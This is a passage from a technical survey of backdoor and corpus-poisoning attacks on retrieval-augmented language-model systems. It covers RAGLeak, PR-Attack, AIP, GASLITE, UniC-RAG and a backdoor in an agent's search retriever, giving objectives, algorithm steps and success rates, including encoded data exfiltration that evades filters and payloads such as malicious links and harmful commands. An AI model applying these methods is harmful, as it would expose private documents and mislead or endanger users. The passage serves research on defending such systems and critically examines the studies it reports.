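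Bagwe and colleagues report high success rates with little loss of relevance or usefulness, and say standard fairness tests don't detect the attack. This may be because the harm depends on both the encoder and the documents, so a test of either alone could miss it.

### When an agent writes the later queries

An agent may search several times before it answers. The user writes the original question, but the agent writes the later queries after reading the earlier results. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) attacked such a system by changing only its retriever, not the agent or the corpus.

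The agent's feedback loop makes a backdoor harder to sustain. If the first search returns irrelevant passages, the agent can detect this, reword its query and find the right passage in the next round. The attacker can't choose the new query or decide when the agent stops, so an attack that works on one search may fail over the whole sequence.

The tested system makes the attacker's task easier by adding the user's question to every new query, so a trigger in the question reaches the retriever each time. If an agent sent only its own queries, the trigger could disappear after the first round.

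To make the attack last, the attacker trains the retriever on records of multi-round searches and adds up the loss over the rounds:

L = L_clean − λ · Σ log [ exp(s(x_t, p_t)/τ) / Σ exp(s(x_t, d)/τ) ]

L_clean is the loss for ordinary retrieval, λ sets the strength of the attack and τ plays the same role as α above. The outer sum covers the rounds t. In each round, x_t is the triggered question joined to the agent's query, p_t is the passage the attacker wants to rank first, and d runs over all the candidate passages. The choice of p_t determines what the attack does:

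- **Hiding evidence.** The attacker promotes passages that the original retriever ranked among the least relevant.
- **Repeating a document.** The attacker promotes the same existing document in every round.
- **Prolonging the search.** The attacker trains a separate model to predict which passages lead the agent to stop, then promotes passages that don't.

Xu, Hua and Xiao tested the attacks on two retrievers, using questions from HotpotQA and TriviaQA. They measured answer quality with F1, a score for word overlap with the reference answer. Hiding evidence lowered F1 by 19 to 31 points. On questions without the trigger, the altered retrievers stayed within two points of the originals.

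Most of these tests inserted the trigger into existing questions, and the extra word could itself have made retrieval a little worse. A smaller test avoided this problem by using 90 questions that already contained one of the triggers, an ordinary noun, and comparing the original and altered retrievers on identical text. F1 fell by 14 to 35 points, so the backdoor caused harm even when no one inserted a trigger.

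The repeated document, an article about an Italian cathedral, reached the top three in every round for at least 99.8% of triggered questions. Training on complete searches seems to overcome the problem of changing queries in short searches. The agent averaged only two and a half to three rounds in this test, so the result may not hold for an agent that searches dozens of times.

F1 fell by 22 to 30 points in the same test, but the agent didn't give an answer chosen by the attacker, because the article about a cathedral didn't contain one. The main limitation of changing only the retriever is that the attacker can hide or promote documents already in the corpus, but can't make the agent repeat a particular falsehood unless one of those documents states it.

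Prolonging the search costs the victim money and reduces accuracy. At the highest of three trigger strengths, the agent ran 78% to 88% more rounds, its context grew by 81% to 87%, and it took 80% to 126% longer to answer. F1 fell by 24 to 29 points, so the extra searching did not make up for the poor evidence.

Further training on clean data did not remove the evidence-hiding backdoor. After five or more passes through 27,500 clean examples, questions containing the trigger still scored 23 to 30 points below clean ones. Xu, Hua and Xiao describe a way to make the altered retriever harder to detect with existing backdoor detectors.

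### RAGLeak: a generator that reveals the documents

A backdoor in the generator can expose private documents instead of changing what the system tells its users. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who supplies a fine-tuned generator to a company, which connects it to its own retriever and files. The attacker knows nothing about the retriever or the files but can send questions to the finished system. When a question contains the trigger, the generator outputs the retrieved documents in encoded form, and the attacker decodes them with another language model.

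The attacker trains this behaviour on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples in which the trigger leads to encoded text. In the main tests, 40% of the training examples were poisoned. The trigger is an emoji, chosen because it has little effect on retrieval. Adding it left the top three documents unchanged for 80% to 86% of questions. Phantom's trigger, by contrast, has to change what the system retrieves.

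The main tests used three open generators of about 3 billion parameters each. An extraction counted as successful if the decoded text had a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 against the retrieved documents. ROUGE-L measures overlap based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order.

| Data | No attack | RAGLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 0–1% | 91–100% |
| Company emails | 0% | 58–73% |
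| Computer code | 40–44% | 86–88% |

The code results need a baseline because normal answers to programming questions often resemble the retrieved code. RAGLeak added 43 to 46 points over that baseline. On medical conversations and emails, nearly all of the success came from the attack. RAGLeak also worked on Qwen3.5-4B, a 2026 model, with success rates of 71% to 100%.

Encoding the documents helps the attacker avoid filters. A filter that blocked answers too similar to the retrieved text stopped every extraction by two older backdoors, one that copied documents and one that paraphrased them, but it had almost no effect on RAGLeak. Further training on clean data didn't reliably remove RAGLeak's backdoor, and success rates afterwards ranged from 54% to 100%.

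The *RAGLeak* paper also tested a simple defense that does catch the encoded answers, in which a second language model checks whether the answer fits the question. GPT-5.5 flagged every encoded answer, and a separate copy of each generator flagged 94% to 100%. The average delay was about one second. Encoded text is an obvious mismatch for a medical question, so the check might work less well against an encoding disguised as a normal answer.

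### PR-Attack: a switch in the prompt

*PR-Attack* (Jiao, Wang and Yang, 2025) describes an attacker who provides the user's prompt and plants one short passage for each target question. The attacker can activate the trigger when they choose, such as just after an earthquake, when false information spreads quickly. At other times, the system gives correct answers and attracts no attention.

The retriever returns the planted passage whether or not the trigger is active. The trigger changes only what the generator does with it. For each target question, the attacker minimises

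L = −log Pr(false answer | question, passages, prompt, trigger) − log Pr(correct answer | question, passages, prompt) − λ · sim(question, planted passage)

The last term gets the passage retrieved, and the other two make the model give the false answer when the trigger is present and the correct one when it is absent. Because the passage appears in the results even without the trigger, someone who inspects the retrieved text has more chances to find it than in Phantom.

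The attacker alternates between optimising the passage and the prompt. With the prompt fixed, the attacker makes small random changes to the probabilities from which the passage's 20 tokens are drawn, runs retrieval again and estimates which direction of change lowers the loss. With the passage fixed, the attacker improves the prompt by ordinary gradient descent. Jiao and colleagues call this a bilevel problem because every change to a passage can alter the top-k results on which the generator's loss depends.

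In tests with Contriever and six small open generators, PR-Attack succeeded on 91% to 100% of target questions. PoisonedRAG, also limited to one passage per question, succeeded on 51% to 86%. PR-Attack has an advantage in this comparison because its attacker controls the prompt as well as the corpus and optimises both against the generator.

With the trigger off, the attacked systems answered 84% to 97% of questions correctly, compared with 62% to 92% for the same systems without an attack. Jiao and colleagues treat this as evidence of stealth. More likely, accuracy improved because the loss directly rewards correct answers to the target questions, so the improvement may not extend to other questions.

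A more serious practical problem is that PR-Attack optimises a soft prompt, a set of 15 trainable vectors that the model receives alongside the text. Jiao and colleagues point to online marketplaces where people buy prompts, but those prompts are text, and a user can't paste vectors into a chat window. The attack therefore suits a malicious service provider better than a seller of ordinary prompts.

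### AIP: a trigger in a shared template

In AIP (adversarial instructional prompt), the attacker posts a readable, helpful-looking prompt template on a site such as GitHub or Reddit, and users add it to their own questions. The template contains a natural but uncommon phrase that also appears in five planted documents. The attack is meant to work only when the question also concerns a subject the attacker has chosen. With a template that asks for affordable treatments, for example, the system might recommend a particular drug when asked about parasites but answer questions about kidney disease normally.

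A language model proposes the phrase and revises it until the template reads fluently and stays close to its original meaning. The attacker then writes varied versions of the questions users might ask, and improves the template and documents together with a genetic algorithm. This method makes many small variations, keeps the best and combines them. Its score is

f = λ₁f₁ − λ₂f₂ + λ₃f₃

Here f₁ is the average similarity between the planted documents and the template joined to a question on the chosen subject, and f₂ is the same measure for the clean documents. f₃ is the similarity between the clean documents and the template joined to a question on another subject. The score doesn't directly penalize planted documents that match questions on other subjects, so the attack may also activate on those questions.

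Chaturvedi and colleagues call AIP a black-box attack because it needs no gradients. The attacker still needs similarity scores, either from the victim's retriever or from a substitute that behaves like it.

The average attack success rate was 95% on the medical questions, 92% on the Amazon questions and 94% on the film questions. Changing five words of the template reduced the medical figure to 76%, so editing the template protects users only partially. On questions about other subjects, accuracy was 5 to 16 points higher with the template than in a clean system without it, which gives people a reason to keep using it.

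These figures are probably less precise than they look. Most of the percentages in the paper are multiples of 1/21, which suggests about 21 test questions per setting. Chaturvedi and colleagues also used a language model to adapt the three knowledge bases to their templates, so an unmodified corpus might give different results. They didn't test whether people would find the template suspicious or choose to use it.

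### How realistic is the access?

These attacks require different kinds of access, and some require two.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | How the trigger arrives |
|---|---|---|
| TrojanRAG | retriever and corpus | the attacker types it, or the user does by chance |
| BiasRAG | query encoder and corpus | the user asks about the group |
| Agentic-search backdoor | retriever | the user types a common word |
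| RAGLeak | generator | the attacker types it |
| PR-Attack | prompt and corpus | the attacker activates it in the prompt |
| AIP | template and corpus | the user copies the template |

Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume attackers can access a retriever's internals or control users' queries. This is right for most outsiders. A company that runs its own retriever doesn't let strangers retrain it, and an attacker who could break in and replace the model could probably do more direct damage.

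In the supply-chain argument, the attacker doesn't need to break in because the victim installs the altered model voluntarily. Developers often download a retriever because training one is expensive. Xu, Hua and Xiao add that planting documents can be harder than supplying an altered model. If a company indexes only official technical manuals, for example, an attacker can read them but can't add pages. The RAGLeak paper makes a similar argument about generators, pointing to companies that offer fine-tuning services and to public add-on weights for RAG, including some from IBM.

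These examples show that developers use other people's weights, but not that they would install weights from an unknown publisher. A developer who downloads Contriever from its original source, or an add-on from IBM, is exposed only if someone has compromised that source. The risk seems greater for specialised models, such as a retriever tuned for medical records, because developers may have few well-known options.

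An attacker who needs two kinds of access is also less likely to get both. TrojanRAG's attacker gets both by distributing the retriever and the knowledge base together, but a company that wants to search its own files has little reason to install someone else's documents. The agentic-search backdoor and RAGLeak avoid this problem by requiring control of only one model each. RAGLeak gives the attacker more of the two, but only if the attacker can send questions to the finished system, which is possible with a public medical chatbot but usually not with an internal company tool.

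## GASLITE: passages aimed at all questions about one subject

An attacker who can't tamper with a model or get a trigger into anyone's prompt may still know what people will ask about. For example, someone who wants to damage a politician's reputation can't predict the wording of each question, but can be confident that many will be about the politician. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) designed an attack for this situation in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*. It targets a wider range of questions than PoisonedRAG, which targets a single question, but a narrower range than Zhong's attack, which targets questions on every subject.

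GASLITE's attacker has white-box access to the retriever and can add passages to the corpus but can't read the existing ones. Each poisoned passage starts with the attacker's fixed message and ends with about 100 tokens that the attacker optimises for retrieval. Ben-Tov and Sharif call these tokens a "trigger", but users never type them and they don't activate anything. They serve the same purpose as the retrieval part of a PoisonedRAG passage.

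### Three levels of knowledge

Ben-Tov and Sharif classify attackers by what they know about the target questions. An attacker who "knows all" has the exact list, which may contain only one question. An attacker who "knows what" has a sample of questions about one subject and wants to target other questions about it. An attacker who "knows (almost) nothing" has a sample of general questions and wants to target questions about anything, as in Zhong's attack.

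Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that the middle case is the most realistic, because promoters usually want to reach an audience that is already interested. The need for sample questions isn't a serious obstacle. The attack sometimes worked about as well when they replaced the real questions with about 250 per subject written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Why the passage points towards the centroid

A poisoned passage a reaches the top-k for a question q when

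E(q) · E(a) > ε(q)

where ε(q) is the score of the k-th best passage already in the corpus. The attacker would like to satisfy this for as many questions as possible, but can't calculate ε(q) without reading the corpus. Counting successes also gives no gradient to follow, because a small change to the passage usually leaves the count the same. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore maximise the average similarity instead, as Zhong and colleagues did, which amounts to maximising

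c · E(a), where c is the centroid, or average, of the question embeddings

Suppose all the embeddings have length 1, as they effectively do under cosine similarity. Then c · E(a) is the length of c multiplied by the cosine of the angle between c and E(a). The attacker can't change the length of c, so the best passage is one whose embedding points in the same direction as the centroid c. Its average similarity to the questions is then the length of c. This length is 1 if all the questions have the same embedding and close to 0 if they are scattered in all directions, so it measures how well a single passage can match the whole group.

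For example, suppose three questions have embeddings q₁ = (1, 0), q₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and q₃ = (0, 1). Their centroid is (0.6, 0.533), with length 0.803. The table compares four directions for the poisoned passage's embedding.

| Passage direction | Similarity to q₁ | q₂ | q₃ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as q₁ | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.600 |
| Same as q₂ | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.800 |
| Centroid | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.803 |
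| Halfway between q₁ and q₃ | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.801 |

The centroid has the highest average, as expected from the algebra. But if a passage needs a similarity above 0.7 to reach the top-k, the centroid passage fails to reach it for q₃, while the passage halfway between q₁ and q₃ reaches it for all three questions. This contradicts Ben-Tov and Sharif's claim that fully maximising the average guarantees a place in the top-k. Their measurements support the weaker claim that as the average rose during optimisation, the passage reached the top 10 for a larger share of unseen questions.

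### Finding the text

The attacker still has to find text whose embedding points in that direction. GASLITE starts from ordinary text and repeats these steps 100 times:

1. Make 50 copies of the current text, each with one random token changed, and average their gradients. This gives a more reliable estimate than a single gradient.
2. Choose 20 token positions at random.
3. At each position in turn, use the averaged gradient to shortlist 128 replacements, calculate their true similarity to the centroid and keep the best.

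HotFlip changes one token per gradient, while GASLITE reuses each gradient for 20 changes.

In step 3, GASLITE also discards any candidate whose tokens would change when converted to text and back. An attacker uploads text, which the retriever splits into tokens again, sometimes differently from how the attacker did. A passage that scores well as a list of tokens can therefore score badly once it is in the corpus. Zhong's attack doesn't check for this, and its original tests assumed the attacker controlled the tokens directly, so they probably overstated how well the attack would work with uploaded text.

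Ben-Tov and Sharif tested each of these features by removing it, using one passage about Harry Potter and the retriever E5. With the full method, the passage ranked in the top 10 for 84.6% of the questions used in the optimisation. The share fell to 80.7% with one change per gradient, 74.4% without the text check and 71.2% without averaging.

They also gave GASLITE, Zhong's method, GCG and another jailbreak method the same running time on this task, and GASLITE did best. But the same researchers got a different result in *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), which compared 14 search methods with equal computing budgets on four retrievers and eight subjects. Two variants of GCG came first and second and GCG itself third, all ahead of GASLITE. The new test used a shorter retrieval part of 30 tokens, and GASLITE made only 7 changes per gradient instead of 20. GASLITE's advantage over GCG therefore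 seems to depend on the settings.

### Dividing the questions among several passages

An attacker who can insert several passages must decide which questions each one should target. This resembles the set-cover problem of finding the fewest sets that together include every item on a list. Here the items are questions, and each possible passage corresponds to the set of questions for which it would reach the top-k.

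Set cover is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and Ben-Tov and Sharif claim that the attacker's problem is NP-hard too. Their printed proof has a gap. It requires every passage vector to have length 1, but then represents a passage that covers several questions by a vector with several 1s, which is longer than 1. The claim is still probably correct, because even covering points on a plane with as few equal-sized discs as possible is NP-hard.

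In practice, the attacker needs a good approximation. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared k-means, which Zhong's attack already used, with other clustering methods and several versions of a greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks the candidate covering the most questions not yet covered. K-means did best overall. With fewer than 100 passages, one greedy version was ahead by about half a percentage point on some retrievers, but it needs the score of each question's tenth-ranked passage, which requires access to the corpus.

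In the three-question example, k-means with two groups would put q₁ and q₂ in one group and q₃ in the other. One passage would then have a similarity of 0.95 to both q₁ and q₂, and the other would match q₃ exactly, so the attack would reach all three questions.

### One known question

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine retrievers on the full MS MARCO corpus. When each passage targeted one known question, GASLITE's passage ranked first for every question on all nine retrievers. Passages that only added a copy of the question after the attacker's message reached the top 10 for 31% to 96% of questions, depending on the retriever. PoisonedRAG's black-box version also copies the question, so it may be less reliable on some retrievers than its results suggest. However, its messages concern the question, while the messages in this test were unrelated toxic statements.

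Later attacks on single questions don't need the retriever's weights. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports retrieval rates close to 100% on eight embedding models using only API access, for as little as $0.21 per question on OpenAI's models.

The text doesn't have to mean anything. Gupta (2026), in *NONSENSE*, started with a string of punctuation and changed one character at a time, keeping each change that raised the similarity score and rejecting any string that contained a word from the question. In 32 of 35 combinations of dataset and retriever, the resulting strings scored higher on average than the best relevant passage. The corpora were small, with at most 57,600 documents, but the comparison with relevant passages doesn't depend on corpus size. The attack worked less well on ColBERTv2, which compares texts token by token, and relevant passages scored higher on five of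 its seven datasets.

### One subject, and every subject

For the middle case, Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight nouns that appear often in MS MARCO questions, including "iPhone", "vaccine", "mortgage" and "Boston". They optimised passages on half of the questions about each subject and tested them on the other half. For the broadest case, they optimised 100 passages on 25,000 general questions and tested them on about 7,000 others. The table gives the share of test questions for which at least one poisoned passage reached the top 10.

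| Retriever | Scoring rule | One subject, 1 passage | One subject, 10 passages | All subjects, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 99.9% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | 99.2% | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| Arctic | cosine | 51.4% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| E5 | cosine | 42.6% | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| ANCE | dot product | 29.2% | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| mMPNet | dot product | 24.7% | 55.6% | 5.7% |
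| GTR-T5 | cosine | 17.0% | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| MiniLM | cosine | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| aMPNet | cosine | 5.0% | 26.5% | 0.5% |

Ten passages, about 0.0001% of this corpus, were retrieved for most of the questions about a subject on six of the nine retrievers. Averaged across all nine, GASLITE's passages were retrieved for a little over 60% of the questions, compared with 16% for Zhong's method and 1% for passages filled with copied questions. Copying works for one question but not for a whole subject, because the attacker doesn't know what users will ask.

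Some of the success comes from test questions that closely resemble the sample. On the 30% of test questions least like any in the sample, the success rate fell from 64% to 57% for iPhones and from 72% to 59% for mortgages, so most of the effect remains on less predictable questions.

The ten passages reached the top 100 for nearly every question on all nine retrievers. In a system that retrieves a long list and then reranks it, the reranker's input would therefore almost always include a poisoned passage.

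Targeting every subject is much harder. With 100 passages, GASLITE reached fewer than one in five questions on every retriever except the two Contrievers. The rate also depends on the question set. For E5, it was 45.4% on Natural Questions, nearly five times its rate on MS MARCO.

To find out what limits the attack, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated a perfect search by placing vectors at the centroids, without looking for text to match them. In the subject tests, GASLITE achieved most of this ideal attack's success. In the broad tests on MS MARCO, the ideal attack reached 47.1% of questions on E5 and 81.1% on Arctic, compared with GASLITE's 9.5% and 18.6%, so a better search for text could make the attack much stronger on those retrievers. On MiniLM, the ideal attack reached only 1.3%, so the attacker would need many more passages.

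### Tests on a chat application and a simulated shop search

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested the attack on OpenWebUI, an open-source application for chatting with a language model about one's own documents. They loaded the seven Harry Potter books and inserted ten poisoned passages, built earlier from MS MARCO questions, at random places in the first one. The application split the books into chunks without regard to where each passage began or ended. The default retriever was MiniLM, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers.

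A poisoned passage reached the top three for 65% of 20 questions about how the books portray Harry, compared with 5% when the researchers inserted the message without the optimised text. The answers expressed a negative view of him in 35% of cases, and in none with the message alone. The attack therefore worked despite chunking and on an unfamiliar corpus, but it changed the answer in only about half of the cases where a poisoned passage reached the top three.

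The 35% represents only seven answers, and some of those may have been only mildly negative. In one answer that the paper presents as negative, the model attributes the criticism to the retrieved context and adds that readers' opinions vary. The message was only an unfavourable opinion, so these results don't show how often a more persuasive payload would work.

A second test simulated a search for phones. Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a brand and added ten advertisements for it to MS MARCO, along with 200 passages promoting real brands. The plain advertisements never reached the top 10 results. With GASLITE's text added, they reached the top 10 for 76.2% of unseen questions about buying a phone. Passages that mentioned Apple or the iPhone reached it for 75.0%, although the corpus contained about 115,000 of them.

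These tests assumed access to the retriever's weights. In 2026, Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the Harry Potter attack on an OpenAI embedding model available only through an API, replacing GASLITE's gradients with random search. Ten passages among 8 million reached the top 10 for 72% to 76% of unseen questions on the OpenAI model and E5. An attacker can therefore target a whole subject without the retriever's weights, as long as they can get embeddings from it. But GASLITE's passages transferred mainly between closely related models, so the attacker still needs to know which retriever the victim uses.

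### Contriever as an outlier

One GASLITE passage was retrieved for nearly every question about a subject on Contriever, but for only 5% to 51% of them on retrievers outside Contriever's family. PoisonedRAG, Phantom and PR-Attack all used Contriever in their main tests, so their results may apply less well to other retrievers. This problem is probably worst for attacks that depend on optimised text, like Phantom, and smaller for PoisonedRAG's black-box version.

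Contriever and Contriever-MS are probably vulnerable to attacks on one subject because both use the dot product and allow the attacker to create passages with unusually long embeddings. In the single-question test on Contriever, GASLITE's passages had an average score of 3.45, while passages that copied the question scored 1.41. Training data is a less likely explanation. Contriever is the only one of the nine retrievers that was not trained on MS MARCO, the dataset used in the attack, but Contriever-MS was trained on it and is almost as vulnerable.

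Tests on newer retrievers confirm that Contriever is unusually vulnerable. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) attacked eight retrievers with 50 passages built with HotFlip from general questions. The passages reached the top 20 for 89% to 99.5% of questions on Contriever, depending on the dataset, but for no more than 55% on any of the other seven. On GTE, a retriever built from a large language model, they never reached the top 20.

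The newer retrievers may still be vulnerable to GASLITE, which searches more effectively and can focus on one subject. With ten passages per subject, GASLITE reached 43% of questions on the smallest Qwen3 retriever and 53% on GTE-ModernBERT, a different model from the GTE that Li and colleagues tested. On Stella, a larger retriever, it reached 20%.

### Scoring rules and narrow cones

Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that retrievers using the dot product are more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity. This is true of the averages, but mostly because of the two Contrievers. Without them, ten passages reached an average of 58% of questions on the dot-product retrievers and 52% on the cosine ones. The two most vulnerable of the remaining retrievers, Arctic and E5, use cosine similarity. Only two dot-product retrievers remain, too few to settle the question. The attack also had limited success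 in making embeddings longer on some dot-product retrievers, such as mMPNet.

The shape of the embedding space may explain more about why some retrievers are easier to attack than others. If a retriever spread its embeddings evenly in all directions, two random texts would have a cosine similarity close to zero. On E5 and several other retrievers, random texts are much more similar because the embeddings are concentrated in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that retrievers with narrower cones tended to be easier to attack. This fits the centroid calculation, because questions whose embeddings point in similar directions have a longer centroid, and a single passage can be close to more of them. But legitimate passages also score higher in a narrow cone, so the attacker's passage needs a higher score to outrank them.

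Two later papers found similar patterns. *MemPoison* reports that its trigger attack on agent memory tended to work better on retrievers with narrower cones. Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between narrower cones and successful corpus poisoning on MS MARCO (r = 0.91, excluding Contriever), but no comparable correlation on their other two datasets. Each comparison included few retrievers, so some other difference between them could explain these patterns.

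Li and colleagues also retrained a small Qwen3 retriever to spread out its embeddings. This lowered the average similarity between documents from 0.80 to 0.14 without making retrieval worse, but the retriever was no better at handling reworded questions. They didn't test it against poisoning, so it is still unclear whether spreading out embeddings would protect a retriever.

### A subject compared with a trigger word

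In these experiments, a subject is very similar to one of Phantom's triggers. Ben-Tov and Sharif built each set of questions around a noun, and Phantom's main tests used real questions containing a brand or a celebrity's name. The main difference is that, when optimising a passage, Phantom and BadRAG penalise it for matching questions without the trigger, while GASLITE only rewards it for matching questions about the subject.

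In the earlier Phantom example, the trigger moved a question's embedding from (2, 0) to (2, 1). Phantom's attacker aims along the difference, (0, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.45 to the triggered question and 0 to the plain one. GASLITE's attacker would aim at (2, 1) itself, which has a similarity of 1 to the triggered question but also 0.89 to the plain one. Phantom's attacker accepts a lower similarity to the target questions to keep the passage out of the results for other questions.

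GASLITE's passages may still be fairly selective, because questions on unrelated subjects usually have different embeddings and other passages that match them better. Ben-Tov and Sharif measured success only on the chosen subject, so their results don't show how often the passages are retrieved for other questions. Stray retrievals would matter little to someone advertising a phone, but more to an attacker whose payload makes the system refuse to answer, since each unexpected refusal could lead someone to investigate.

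## UniC-RAG: balanced clusters that cover hundreds of unrelated questions

With GASLITE, an attacker can cover one subject with ten passages, but on most retrievers even a hundred passages reach few questions when the subjects vary. Some attackers don't care what the user asks about. Someone spreading a phishing link, for example, gains from every answer that contains it. Geng and colleagues designed UniC-RAG for this kind of attacker. Their main tests used 100 planted passages to try to impose one output on 500 questions with no common topic, and other tests used up to 2,000 questions.

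The attacker has a list of questions Q and an objective O, such as "the answer contains this link". In the notation used earlier, the attacker looks for the set of passages Γ that maximises

(1/|Q|) · Σ V(F(q, R(q, D ∪ Γ)), O), summed over every q in Q

where V measures whether the output meets the objective. Because O is the same for every question, the attacker can reuse one payload in every passage. The difficulty lies in getting 100 passages retrieved for 500 different questions.

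### Filling the clusters one at a time

UniC-RAG's attacker divides the questions into as many clusters as there are passages and aims one passage at each. The clusters have a quota, which is the number of questions divided by the number of clusters, rounded down. With 500 questions and 100 clusters, the quota is five. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one question at random for each cluster.
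2. Take the first cluster and add the unassigned question with the highest average similarity to its current members. Repeat until the cluster meets its quota.
3. Do the same for each of the other clusters in turn.
4. Add any leftover question to the cluster with which it has the highest average similarity.

Suppose six questions have embeddings of length 1 that point at 0°, 10°, 20°, 30°, 80° and 90°, so the similarity of two questions is the cosine of the angle between them. With two clusters, each cluster has a quota of three questions. The random draw picks the question at 0° for the first cluster and the one at 80° for the second.

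| Cluster so far | Average similarity of the unassigned questions | Added |
|---|---|---|
| First: 0° | 10° (0.98), 20° (0.94), 30° (0.87), 90° (0.00) | 10° |
| First: 0°, 10° | 20° (0.96), 30° (0.90), 90° (0.09) | 20° |
| Second: 80° | 90° (0.98), 30° (0.64) | 90° |
| Second: 80°, 90° | 30° (0.57) | 30° |

The question at 30° is much closer to the first cluster, but that cluster was full, and it was the only question left to add to the second. This problem gets worse with more clusters. When the attacker divides 500 questions among 100 clusters, the last cluster consists of its random first member and the final four unassigned questions, however little they have in common.

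Six questions divide evenly between two clusters, so none were left over for step 4 to assign. If there were a seventh question at 45°, the quota would still be three, and the second cluster would take that question instead of the one at 30°. The question at 30° would then join the first cluster, where its average similarity is 0.93, compared with 0.70 in the second. Step 4 doesn't limit cluster size, so many leftover questions could end up in one cluster, but 500 questions divide evenly into 100 clusters and leave none over.

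The result also depends on which questions are randomly drawn as the first members. If they had been the questions at 10° and 20°, the first cluster would have added those at 0° and 30°, leaving the question at 20° with those at 80° and 90°. K-means moves questions between groups until the groups stop changing, but this algorithm never revises an assignment.

### Why equal sizes can help

K-means would split the six questions into a group of four and a group of two. The group of four is slightly more spread out than the first balanced cluster, but the group of two is much tighter than the second balanced cluster, so the k-means split is tighter overall. In two dimensions, then, equal sizes seem only to make the clusters looser overall. Equal sizes help in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, where many questions can all be equally unlike one another.

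Suppose every pair of questions in a group of N has similarity s. A passage aimed at the centroid, the best direction for the average, then has the same similarity to every question in the group:

√((1 + (N − 1) · s) / N)

If s is 0.3, this similarity is 1.00 for a single question, 0.81 for a group of two, 0.66 for a group of five and 0.57 for a group of 25. If a passage needs 0.65 to reach the top-k, it is retrieved for every question in a group of five and for none in a group of 25. A passage for a single question scores far above 0.65, but the excess doesn't help the attacker. An attacker with a fixed number of passages therefore does better with five questions per passage than with 25 for some passages and one for others.

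Real groups are less uniform than this, and the attacker still has to find text whose embedding points towards the centroid. But the calculation suggests that balance should matter most when the questions are varied and the passages only just reach the top-k.

### One payload and a hundred retrieval parts

As in PoisonedRAG, each passage joins a retrieval part rᵢ to a payload g that the attacker has already written. For cluster Cᵢ, the attacker chooses the rᵢ that maximises

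(1/|Cᵢ|) · Σ sim(E(rᵢ joined to g), E(q)), summed over every q in Cᵢ

This objective is the same as in the first clustering attack, except that it adds a fixed payload. The attacker searches for rᵢ with HotFlip, using 50 tokens and 500 steps by default.

UniC-RAG also starts the search for each cluster's retrieval part from the previous cluster's finished text, except for the first, which starts from blank tokens. Geng and colleagues call this greedy initialisation. They argue that it is faster than starting again because the earlier text already contains patterns that get it retrieved, which the attacker can adapt to the new questions. The last clusters, which have the least coherent questions, may therefore have the best starting text.

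In tests, longer retrieval parts raised the retrieval success rate, but the attack success rate rose and then fell. More search steps had a similar effect. Geng and colleagues suggest that the optimised text comes to dominate the passage, making the payload less prominent.

### Results on four datasets

Geng and colleagues tested UniC-RAG on Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS MARCO and a full copy of Wikipedia, with corpora of 3.7 million to 47.8 million passages. Because the Wikipedia copy came without questions, they used those from Natural Questions. The main tests paired Contriever with Llama 3 8B. Further tests covered four retrievers and seven generators in all, the newest from 2024.

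UniC-RAG achieved an average retrieval success rate of 93.2% and an average attack success rate of 81.2% across the four datasets and top-k settings of 5, 10 and 20. At top 5, the averages were 91.5% and 78.6%. The UniC-RAG abstract says the attack can exceed 90% success against a large set of questions, but in the main results the attack success rate exceeded 90% only on HotpotQA. On the other three datasets, it ranged from 68% to 87%.

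A larger corpus made the attack a little harder. Between the Natural Questions corpus and the full Wikipedia copy, which is almost 13 times the size, the top-5 retrieval rate fell from 94.2% to 87.6% and the attack success rate fell from 82.2% to 68.2%. The attack still changed most of the answers with 100 passages among 47.8 million.

HotpotQA was exceptionally easy to attack. Even when Geng and colleagues grouped its questions at random, the malicious passages reached the top 5 for 98.6% of the questions. Nearly all their further tests, including those on other retrievers, generators and payloads and on larger sets of questions, also used HotpotQA, so they may make the attack look more robust than it would be on other datasets.

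The table shows how the choice of payload affected the results on HotpotQA. Each cell gives the range across several payloads with the same purpose.

| Purpose of the payload | Retrieval, top 5 | Attack success, top 5 | Attack success, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a malicious link | 99.6–100% | 80.8–98.4% | 82.8–99.4% |
| Output a harmful command | 87.6–89.8% | 45.6–56.8% | 63.0–73.0% |
| Refuse to answer | 99.4–99.6% | 85.0–85.6% | 93.6–98.2% |

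Harmful commands were the hardest output to produce. Their passages were retrieved less often, probably because the text of a command moves the passage's embedding away from those of ordinary questions. The generator also followed the retrieved passages less often. A success rate of about half would still be serious for an agent that runs commands automatically, but the tests checked only whether the command appeared in the output. They also used text matching for links, so an answer that repeated a link to warn against it would count as a success. For refusals, another language model judged whether the system had answered the question. As with some of Phantom's results, there is no refusal rate for the clean system to compare the refusal figures with.

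### How much the clustering adds

Geng and colleagues compared their clustering method with five others, keeping the rest of the attack the same. The table gives the top-5 retrieval success rates.

| Grouping method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups of equal size | 72.2% | 98.6% | 61.2% | 62.6% |
| DBSCAN | 74.0% | 98.6% | 64.2% | 65.2% |
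| HDBSCAN | 63.4% | 98.8% | 61.0% | 60.8% |
| K-means | 82.0% | 99.8% | 69.2% | 76.6% |
| Bisecting k-means | 86.4% | 98.8% | 78.6% | 78.2% |
| Balanced clusters | 94.2% | 99.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% |

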